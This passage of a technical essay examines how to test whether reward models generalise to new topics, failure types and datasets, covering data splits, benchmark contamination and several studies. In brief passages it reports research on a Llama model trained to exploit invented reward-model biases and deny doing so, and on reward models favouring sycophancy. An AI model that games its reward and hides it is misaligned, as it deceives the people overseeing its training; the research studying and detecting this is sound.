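| Prompt-level | New | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Topic-disjoint | New | Mostly new | Shared | Shared |
| Topic and failure type | New | Mostly new | New | Shared |
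| Topic, writer and rewriting prompt | New | Mostly new | Shared | New |

### Templates that recur in every topic

Separating topics does not prevent a reward model from learning the rewriter's habits. Suppose a language model adds the flattery, and 90% of its flattering responses begin with "What a", while no chosen response does. The phrase occurs in all 50 topics, so a reward model can learn to penalize it from 40 of them and apply this to the other 10. If it guessed on the remaining pairs, it would get 95% of the flattery pairs on new topics right. It might still fail to penalize flattery worded differently, such as "Only a true expert would think to ask that."

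Researchers can detect this by checking whether accuracy drops when they write flattery for the same test topics with a different rewriting prompt, or when they delete the recurring text.

Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, tried deletion on JudgeBench, a benchmark that pairs right answers with wrong ones. Its 154 knowledge pairs come from multiple-choice questions that all end with an instruction to repeat the answer's letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses, which still stated their answer once.

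Removing the instruction lowered the accuracy of Skywork's leading reward model, trained on 40 million pairs, from 80.5% to 66.9%. Four other Skywork models lost only 4.6 to 5.9 points, including a version of the same model trained on 14 million fewer pairs. The extra pairs raised accuracy by 5.8 points with the instruction but lowered it by 3.2 points without it.

The sample is small, at 154 pairs. All five models lost accuracy, so the repeated letters probably make the answers easier to compare. The letters appear in both responses, so they can't give away the right answer as the opening "What a" does. The leading model's larger drop suggests that it had become used to questions in this format. Wang couldn't check why because Skywork had not released the training data.

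A strict split can also leave the same template in both training and test data. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to judge how well a text matches a person's writing style, given a sample of it. They split their data by author, with 63 authors for training, 3 for validation and 5 for testing. They also tested on blogs, interviews and chat logs, none of which appeared in training. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.8% and 94.6% on new authors from two collections, and 92.3% on the new genres.

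The author split prevents the model from succeeding by recognising authors, the most obvious shortcut for this task, but the model could still recognise how the researchers made the pairs. The chosen texts are an author's own writing, sometimes with up to six words swapped for synonyms, while many of the rejected texts come from a language model. If the test pairs were made the same way, as they probably were, a reward model could get many of them right by telling human writing from machine writing. Llama 3.1 70B scored 94.3% on both collections with no training on these pairs, so high accuracy doesn't require training on pairs made this way, but the split can't show how the trained model identifies the chosen text.

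### Skywork's data and RewardBench

Test prompts can get into training data without anyone copying them. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that this happened with Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs. The RewardBench team told Skywork that about 5,000 prompts might overlap with the benchmark. The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated with Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. The Magpie method gives a language model an empty chat template, and the model generates a user's question.

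Lambert posted the details online (natolambert, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*). He thinks Meta probably trained Llama on some of the same prompts, which Llama then reproduced. Some of RewardBench's prompts originally came from popular training sets.

The matching script looks for runs of seven or more words that appear in both a training prompt and a benchmark prompt. Skywork's data was not the worst affected.

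| Training data | Matching training prompts | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork 80K, first version | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned version | 445 | 460 |

The cleaned version has 92% fewer matching prompts, but 460 of the 673 affected benchmark prompts still have a match in it. Skywork removed matches only from the Magpie Ultra part and considered the remaining matches probably harmless. Of the 673 prompts, 530 are mathematics or code problems. The six coding subsets have about 50 matches each and cover the same kind of problem in six programming languages, so these matches may largely be the same 50 problems counted six times.

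When Liu and colleagues retrained their reward models on data cleaned to reduce overlap with RewardBench, the average score on that benchmark rose from 92.5% to 93.1% for the smaller model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the larger one. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the deleted pairs expressed preferences that differ from the benchmark's.

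This isn't very surprising, because the script compared only prompts. A shared prompt does much less damage than a shared chosen response, and the training pairs could have different responses and labels from the benchmark pairs. The result is also weak evidence about the effect of shared topics, since the cleaned data still has many other mathematics and code problems.

Later benchmarks have tried to avoid repeated prompts. Malik and colleagues used mostly unpublished prompts for *RewardBench 2*. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) uses existing prompts rewritten to be more varied and complex. Neither method guarantees that the topics are new.

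### Drawing the boundary

Developers should define the topics before generating any responses. If they sort finished pairs instead, they may draw the boundaries to suit the results, and variants of one prompt can end up under different topics. In *Tell Me What To Learn*, Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026) followed this order when they built a test of memory in language models. GPT-4.1-mini sorted 21,918 factual statements into 16 categories before a program combined the statements into short documents. One test set uses categories that occur in training, and another uses categories that don't.

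Separating topics by name isn't enough, because "canals" and "shipping" could both include a question about Suez. An embedding model can turn each prompt into a list of numbers, and prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. Clustering these lists shows which topics overlap, and overlapping topics should go together in either the training set or the evaluation set. If the similarity threshold is too low, a chain of loosely related prompts can merge half the dataset into one cluster, so someone should read the borderline cases.

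*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains language models to reveal behaviour they might otherwise hide. One of its tests involves reward hacking. The researchers left reward hacking and three related topics, including sycophancy, out of one training set because data so similar to the test would have inflated accuracy.

The developer then assigns whole topics at random, for example 35 to training, 5 to validation and 10 to testing. Validation needs its own topics because developers use it to choose between models. If it shares topics with the training data, validation scores will favor the model that has learned those topics best.

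The next step is to look for near-duplicates between the 350 training prompts and the 100 test prompts, which takes only 35,000 comparisons. Matching runs of words finds copies but misses paraphrases, and Wang points out that shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question may be enough to hide a match. Comparing embeddings catches more of these cases. It is usually better to delete the training copy than the test copy, so that the test set keeps its range of prompts.

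The finished split still needs to be checked for duplicates. Singh and colleagues made sure that no problem identifier appeared in both training and testing, but they later found that 298 of their 950 test items (31.4%) repeated a training problem word for word, because 34 problems had entered the dataset again under new identifiers. In 44 test items, the translation was also identical to one in training.

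The final version of their reward model ranked faithful translations above unfaithful ones 96.1% of the time on the whole test set, 98.2% on the repeated problems and 95.5% on the others. Separate results were needed to show that the overlap did little harm here. To do the same for topics, developers can sort test pairs by how similar each pair's prompt is to the nearest training prompt. If accuracy falls as similarity falls, familiarity probably helps the reward model, although unusual prompts may also be harder.

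### The same models under both splits

The most direct comparison comes from text classification, and reward modelling seems to lack an equivalent. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) trained two models to tell real news articles from fake ones, using 38,826 articles from a widely used dataset. One was a simple linear model based on counts of words and two-word phrases, and the other was DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Verma tested both on a random split and on a topic-disjoint split, where the training articles were mostly about American politics and the test articles covered other subjects, such as world news.

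The ranking figures measure how often a fake article got a higher "fake" score than a real one. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that the model flags.

| Measure | Linear, random | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, random | DistilBERT, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rankings | 99.95% | 98.72% | 100.00% | 96.54% |
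| F1 | 0.991 | 0.807 | 0.999 | 0.259 |
| F1, same share of fake articles | 0.991 | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.689 |

Much of the steep drop in F1 has little to do with recognising fake news. Only 12% of the articles on the new topics were fake, compared with 46% under the random split, and the models' thresholds for calling an article fake no longer suited the data. The ranking figure is the closest to pairwise accuracy, because it doesn't depend on a threshold or on the share of fake articles. It fell by only 1.2 points for the linear model and 3.5 for DistilBERT, though the linear model still misranked about 25 times as many pairs as before.

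The choice of split also changes which model looks better. DistilBERT does better under the random split but worse on new topics, so a developer who used only the random split would choose the wrong model for new topics. Validation did not reveal this weakness because its articles came from the training topics. DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9995 in validation and 0.259 in the test.

Topic doesn't account for the whole drop, because changing the topics also changed the sources. All the real articles came from one news agency, and the subject labels of the fake ones partly reflect where they appeared. Verma also tried splitting the articles by date, which hardly affected the rankings, apparently because each publisher's style stayed the same. A split is therefore a demanding test only if the features the model relies on differ between the training and test data.

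News classification also differs from reward modelling. In this dataset, an article's source reveals its label, much as the writer reveals which response was chosen in preference data where one model wrote all the chosen responses. The drop could be smaller if the rejected responses were close copies of the chosen ones. Verma's results are good evidence that a random split can hide a serious weakness, but they don't show how large that weakness is in a typical reward model.

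### Objections to topic-disjoint tests

One objection is that reward models in use do meet familiar topics. Someone who trains a reward model on tax questions may want it to score answers to other tax questions. This is a fair point, and the best response is to report accuracy on new prompts for both familiar and new topics. If a reward model scores 90% on familiar topics and 78% on new ones, and 70% of its work will involve familiar topics, its expected accuracy is

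0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 78% = 86.4%

This argument justifies splitting the data by prompt, but not splitting pairs at random. In use, a reward model scores responses newly written by a language model, so memorising the chosen responses from training helps little.

The held-out topics may also be harder. If the 10 test topics include tax law and quantum mechanics while the training topics include cooking and pets, accuracy would drop even without leakage. Developers can roughly correct for this with a reference model that trained on none of the topics. If it scores 74% on prompts from the training topics and 68% on prompts from the held-out ones, difficulty would account for about 6 of the 12 points that the trained model lost. Developers can also sort the topics into groups of similar difficulty before the split and draw test topics from every group.

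Rotating the held-out topics is better still. The developer reserves two prompts in every topic for testing and divides the 50 topics into five sets of 10. They then train five reward models, leaving out a different set each time, on the remaining eight prompts from each of the other 40 topics, or 1,280 pairs. Each topic is therefore in the training data for four of the models but not the fifth. Comparing the models' accuracy on that topic's two reserved prompts shows the effect of training on the topic, and because the test prompts are the same, the topic's difficulty doesn't bias the comparison.

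Rotation also makes the result depend less on which topics are held out. Some of the roughly 10 billion ways to choose 10 topics out of 50 would give much higher scores than others. If a reward model's true accuracy varies between topics with a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of 10 topics alone adds a margin of error of about ±6 points. More prompts per topic wouldn't reduce it. Testing on all 50 topics in turn cuts it to about ±3 points, though this figure is approximate because any two of the five models share three quarters of their training topics.

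Li and colleagues' main test had 334 pairs but only five authors, so five different authors could have given a noticeably different result. Accuracy can also vary by chance between training runs. When Verma trained DistilBERT five times, its ranking accuracy on new topics averaged 94.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, but it hardly varied under the random split.

Five training runs may be too expensive for a large reward model. A developer who can afford only one should use more topics with fewer prompts each. With 100 topics of five prompts each, the dataset still has 2,000 pairs, but the test set covers 20 topics instead of 10. The margin of error from the choice of topics then falls from about ±6 points to a little over ±4.

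## What carries over to new topics and new failure types

A trained reward model may have to detect a familiar type of failure on a new topic, a new type of failure on a familiar topic, or a new type of failure on a new topic. It can do well at one of these and badly at another, so each needs its own test.

Several studies have partly tested what carries over to new topics and failure types. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, held out eight topics in one test and three categories of preference in another. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained reward models on one task and tested them on very different ones. Razin and colleagues trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code. *Split Personality Training* left out four types of misbehaviour, but instead of a reward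 model, it trains a component that reports on a language model's answers.

| | Failure types seen in training | New failure types |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar topics | Ordinary tests on new prompts | Jia and colleagues: new preference categories, 94.6%. Clymer and colleagues: tests for specific mistakes, much lower accuracy. *Split Personality Training*: 96.0%, not a reward model |
| New topics | Jia and colleagues: 95.6%. Clymer and colleagues: code to US history, 84%. Razin and colleagues: chat to mathematics and code. LegalRewardBench: Australian to US law | Almost nothing |

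The studies described here provide almost no evidence on how reward models handle new types of failure on new topics. Some of Clymer and colleagues' tests change both at once, but none of the studies holds out topics and failure types separately and then tests the combination. The evidence on new failures is also weaker than it seems, because the prompts in Jia and colleagues' tests name the qualities that matter.

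Two more studies fit none of the cells. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on another, which can change the topics, the failures and the labelling all at once. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested existing reward models whose training data they did not control.

### Preferences stated in the prompt

Jia and colleagues started from 10,794 comparisons that users of the LMArena website had made between two chatbot responses to creative or everyday requests. Two annotators read 50 of these pairs and found both responses acceptable in about 92% of them, so the users' choices seem to reflect taste more than quality.

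GPT-4o then listed criteria that would favour one response in each pair and criteria that would favour the other. Each pair became two samples with opposite labels, each with one of the lists added to the prompt. A response fails if it fits the stated criteria less well than the other response. Each response is preferred in one sample and rejected in the other, so a model that ignores the criteria scores exactly 50% over the two.

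The researchers sorted the prompts into 87 topics and kept 8 of them, with 980 samples, out of training. They also grouped the criteria by meaning and kept 3 broad categories, with 793 samples, for a second test. Each accuracy reported below is an average over five versions of the test: the users' own preferences, the reversed preferences, and three variants of the reversed preferences with some criteria removed, added or replaced.

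| Model | New topics | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 75.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4.1, no extra training | 84.6% | 83.3% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, reads both responses together | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, scores each response separately | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| Trained Qwen3-0.6B, reads both responses together | 61.6% | 51.8% |

On new topics, the 4-billion-parameter model that reads both responses matched 97.0% of the users' preferences and 97.5% of the reversed ones, so it must have been using the criteria. GPT-4.1 matched 95.7% and 89.3%, which suggests that it tends to pick the popular choice even when prompted to pick the opposite. Jia and colleagues don't report accuracy on familiar topics with familiar criteria, but accuracy on new topics was 95.6%, so the change of topic can't have lowered it by more than about four points.

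A version that scores each response separately, as an ordinary reward model does, reached only 71%. The researchers think this is because criteria such as "detailed" are relative, so a response is easier to judge next to another one. That explanation is sensible, but the 95% still doesn't describe the kind of reward model that reinforcement learning usually uses.

The test of new criteria is also easier than a test of new failure types. A model given the criterion "prefer concise responses" only has to apply the word "concise", which the underlying language model had already learned, whereas an ordinary reward model is not given an instruction to check for flattery. GPT-4o also saw both responses when it wrote the criteria for the training and test data, so the criteria fit the responses unusually closely. Test samples have 4.7 criteria on average, and some of these may belong to categories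 seen in training.

### Distant topics and predictable text

Clymer and colleagues built 69 pairs of training and test tasks and fine-tuned LLaMA-30B, an early open language model, as a reward model on the training tasks. After training on Python programming problems, it scored 84% on questions about US history. Training on the history questions themselves gave roughly 97%, so most of the ability carried over between two subjects with almost nothing in common.

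The researchers compared these results with a simple rule that needs no training on preferences: choose the response with the lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text,

perplexity = exp( −average log-probability per token )

so the rule chooses the more predictable response. Across the 69 combinations, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the reward model's accuracy. The reward model agreed with the rule on 70% of the test pairs and with the correct labels on only 66%. It would have looked better if its task had been to imitate the rule.

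Reward models trained directly on the test tasks did nearly perfectly on most of them, and their scores, which serve as an upper limit, hardly correlated with how well other training carried over. So task difficulty probably doesn't explain why training carried over better to some tasks than to others.

Another possible explanation is that the reward model learned to use predictability as a shortcut. The better response was also the more predictable one in 78% of the training pairs for distant topics, because there are many more ways to get something wrong than right. If this were the cause, reward models should favor the more predictable response most consistently when doing so worked best in training. Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relation (a correlation of 0.2), which counts against the idea. They suggest instead that reward models more easily pick up features that are common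 in internet text, such as a helpful and agreeable manner, but they admit that their evidence for this is weak.

Predictability therefore correlates with much of the transfer to distant topics, but it may not be the cause. ChatGPT also wrote many of the rejected responses across these datasets, and this shared source may have helped the transfer.

### Failures missing from the training data

In other tests, the rejected responses had a fault that the training data was not designed to cover. Clymer and colleagues trained LLaMA-30B as a reward model on general instructions and exam questions, then tested it on faults including sycophancy, popular misconceptions and typical human reasoning errors. It did much worse on these tests than on distant topics. If a prompt offered $100 for disobeying an instruction, the model tended to prefer the response that disobeyed. It also preferred accurate answers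 when the prompt explicitly asked for inaccurate ones.

Larger models did better on distant topics but, on average, no better on these tests. The comparison covered only models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, all from 2023 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

They also tried several other training methods on 15 of the hardest combinations and measured

gain = (accuracy after training − accuracy of the perplexity rule) / accuracy after training on the test task

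Ordinary fine-tuning gained 4%, while Mass Mean Shift, which searches for a direction in the model's internal representations that separates good responses from bad ones, gained 12%. The most any method could have gained was about 48%. Yet when the researchers trained on the test tasks directly, ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate, at 94% against 86%, so accuracy on familiar data was a poor guide to which method transfers better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary fine-tuning, because the researchers chose the 15 combinations partly because it did poorly on them.

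*Split Personality Training* reports much better transfer. After a language model answers, a small add-on switches on, reviews the answer and passes or fails it. The researchers tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit invented biases of a reward model and to deny doing so. An add-on trained on seven other types of misbehaviour, but not on reward hacking or the three types related to it, flagged 96.3% of the answers that exploited a bias and passed 95.6% of the others. An ordinary Llama model asked to review the same answers flagged only 46.1%.

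An add-on trained on all eleven types did as well as the one with four types left out, scoring 96.0% overall. But it trained on answers from the ordinary Llama model. The add-on with four types left out trained on answers from the model under test, which may have made up for the missing types.

The reporting task also differs from a reward model's task. The model under test already had the invented biases built in, and the add-on shares its internal states, so the add-on mainly had to learn to report those biases. A reward model has to recognise new failures in text it did not produce.

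### Moving to another preference dataset

Le and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small reward model labels pairs for a larger one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, and tested each reward model on its own dataset and the other two in its group.

The table shows their Llama models. Those in the first three rows were trained on HelpSteer3, and those in the last row were each trained on the dataset named at the top of the column.

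| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 1 billion parameters | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| Student, 8 billion, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| 8 billion, original labels | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
| 8 billion, original labels of the test dataset | 79.3% | 77.3% | 72.6% |

The student lost 21 points on Anthropic Helpful, partly because that dataset is harder. Even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful gets only 72.6%, so the loss from transfer is about 18 points. Nearly 12 of those remain when the larger model trains on HelpSteer3's original labels, so the change of dataset accounts for more of the loss than the teacher's mistakes. Over all 24 tests on new datasets, the change of dataset lowered scores by 5.2 points on average, and the teacher's labels lowered them by another 1.2.

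The student's lead over its teacher carried over well to new datasets. With the simplest training method, the student beat the teacher in 22 of the 24 tests on new datasets, by 2.4 points on average, compared with 9 of 12 tests on its own dataset, by 1.2 points on average. Le and colleagues conclude that gains on the training dataset often fail to carry over, which is right about absolute accuracy in cases like this one.

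Training on a different dataset can produce a higher score than training on the dataset used for the test. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on RAIL, a harmlessness dataset, scored 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 89.3% for one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF.

Response length could explain some of the transfer. The chosen response is the longer one in 56–59% of the helpfulness pairs, but in only 34–43% of the harmlessness pairs. The researchers never trained a reward model on one group and tested it on the other, so a model that had learned to prefer longer or shorter responses was tested only on datasets where that preference improved its accuracy. Separate accuracies for pairs with a longer and a shorter chosen response would show how much length matters.

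To improve transfer, they added a penalty for moving away from the original language model:

loss = preference loss + λ × average squared change in the internal representations

This raised the accuracy of the student trained on HelpSteer3 from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful. It gave the best or joint best result in 41 of 60 comparisons with other weak-to-strong methods, and took about 14% more training time in the measured run. But a Qwen student trained the same way on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points lower than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

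The results probably mean that some of what transfers comes from the underlying language model and that training on one dataset can damage it. They can't show which part of a new dataset causes the trouble, because the prompts, response style and labelling rules all change together.

### When the prompt decides which response is better

*RMGAP* tests whether a reward model's scores reflect what the prompt requires. Zhou and Li had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 prompts, in styles that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each set of responses, they then had models write four new prompts, each with a different response as the best fit. For example, a short, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for the legal meaning, and a long, chatty one suits a talk to teenagers.

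Each response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A reward model that always ranks the four responses in the same order therefore gets 50% of the pairs right and picks the best response 25% of the time.

None of the 24 model set-ups did well. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was the most accurate on pairs, getting 70.0% right, and it picked the best of four responses 49.2% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a far larger language model that wrote out a ranking of all four responses, did about the same, with 69.8% and 49.3%.

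Zhou and Li also wrote every prompt in three ways. Two models with similar accuracy differed widely in how sensitive they were to wording. The Skywork model ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings 58% of the time, and Qwen3-235B did so only 16% of the time.

The benchmark shows that current reward models often miss what a prompt requires, but it can't show whether this is a failure of transfer. Many of the original prompts come from public tests, so their topics were probably familiar to the models, and some of the models may have had little training on matching a style to a prompt.

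### Explicit and implicit reward models

Razin and colleagues call a reward model explicit if its score comes from an added layer, and implicit if it comes from the language model's own probabilities, as in DPO. They trained both kinds on a few hand-written answers that agreed or disagreed with a statement. Both were always right when tested on the same answers. On paraphrased answers to new prompts, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only 1.9% of the time.

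A case with one-word answers shows why. Suppose the training pairs prefer "Yes" to "No", and the test asks whether "Sure" beats "Never". A language model gives every word a raw score z, and turns these into probabilities by dividing each e^z by the sum over all words. That sum cancels in the margin, which leaves

margin = β [ (z_Yes − z_No) − (their difference before training) ]

Training raises z_Yes and lowers z_No. If the internal representations stay fixed, z_Sure and z_Never don't change, so the margin between them stays at zero. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model in this setting gets exactly 50% accuracy on words it has not trained on, however long the training lasts.

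An explicit reward model works with the internal representation h of the whole prompt and response. One training step changes the score of any other response by

change = step size × pull × h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where the dot multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. If the representation of "Sure" resembles that of "Yes" more than that of "No", its score rises too, although the word never appeared in training.

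Implicit reward models can do worse than chance on longer answers. Making one word more likely at some point in a sentence makes the alternatives less likely, including those a paraphrase would use. Training on one way of expressing agreement can therefore lower the score of another.

The researchers also ruled out the explanation that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit models were right 99.3% of the time and the explicit ones 98.0%, even though the implicit models couldn't produce a single correct route.

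The weakness matters for pair groups made by editing. If the only difference between two answers is 1869 or 1896, an implicit reward model can lower its loss by making one number more likely after "opened in", which is no help with the Panama Canal. An explicit one at least has a chance of using whatever the language model represents about false statements. (It may still just memorise the date.)

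On new subjects such as mathematics and code, however, the implicit models generally did no worse than the explicit ones. In *RMGAP*, by contrast, an explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family scored 62.7%, while a DPO model with the same backbone scored 55.4%. The two results are compatible if *RMGAP* mainly tests sensitivity to style and wording, which seems likely. But Zhou and Li didn't train these two models, so other differences in training could also explain the gap.

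### Has the reward model learned the failure?

If a reward model trained on pair groups gets 90% of the padding pairs right on topics it never trained on, it may have learned to recognise padding, but several other things could produce the same figure.

| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Training on other failures taught it to prefer good answers in general | Train a second model without the padding pairs |
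| It prefers predictable text | Separate the test pairs by which response is more predictable |
| It prefers shorter responses | Add pairs in which the longer response is better |
| It recognises the model that wrote the padding | Test on padding from another writer |
| It dislikes a certain style whatever the prompt | Add prompts for which that style is right |

The most informative control is to train a second reward model with the padding pairs replaced by the same number of other pairs. If the first model gets 90% of the padding pairs right on new topics and the second gets 87%, training on padding pairs added only three points, and most of the first model's accuracy comes from the underlying language model or from training on the other failures.

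Both reward models should also be tested on new prompts about familiar topics. If the padding pairs add 20 points on those prompts but only 3 on new topics, most of what the model learned about padding was tied to the topics. This comparison uses one dataset to fill all four cells of the table at the start of the section, and none of the studies described here includes it.

Leaving the padding pairs out of training can't rule out that the model relies on cues that come with padding. If every padded answer in the training data is long and was written by Gemini, leaving out those pairs removes both cues along with the padding, so accuracy falls whichever of them the model was using. Separating them requires pairs in which the cue accompanies the better answer instead. Clymer and colleagues did this for length, with training pairs in which the better response was always shorter and test pairs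 in which it was always longer.

Separating the test pairs by predictability can change the picture just as much. Suppose the better response is the more predictable one in 80% of the pairs, and a reward model gets 95% of those right but only 40% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%

which happens to be the figure for US history after training on code. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, it would be 67.5%.

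### Why the results differ

Accuracies on new topics and datasets range from 53.0% to 96.5%, and differences in design probably explain much of that range. In Jia and colleagues' data, the same procedure defines the better response in training and testing. In Le and colleagues' tests, the HelpSteer3 labels are graded preferences from several human annotators, the UltraFeedback labels come from GPT-4's ratings, and the Anthropic Helpful labels are people's choices between two responses. If the labellers of two datasets have different preferences, a reward model can correctly apply what it learned from one and still lose accuracy on the other. Some of the 5.2-point loss may therefore come from disagreement between labellers rather than a failure to generalise.

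The scoring method also matters. When Jia and colleagues' model scores each response separately, its result falls from 95% to 71%, close to the best result in *RMGAP*. This removes most of the contrast between the two studies, although their tests use different data, so the match may be a coincidence.

The disagreement about new failure types is harder to resolve. Clymer and colleagues' reward models often missed faults they hadn't been trained on, while Jia and colleagues' model handled new criteria almost as well as new topics. The main reason is probably that Jia and colleagues named the criteria in the prompt, while Clymer and colleagues didn't. But Jia and colleagues also used a much newer language model, so either difference could explain the improvement.

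Jia and colleagues' data can't separate the two explanations, because neither response in a pair is clearly better unless a criterion is stated. Pair groups could separate them, because an answer with the wrong date is worse even if no stated criterion mentions dates. A developer could leave wrong dates out of training, then test the reward model on them with and without a line in the prompt that asks for factual accuracy.
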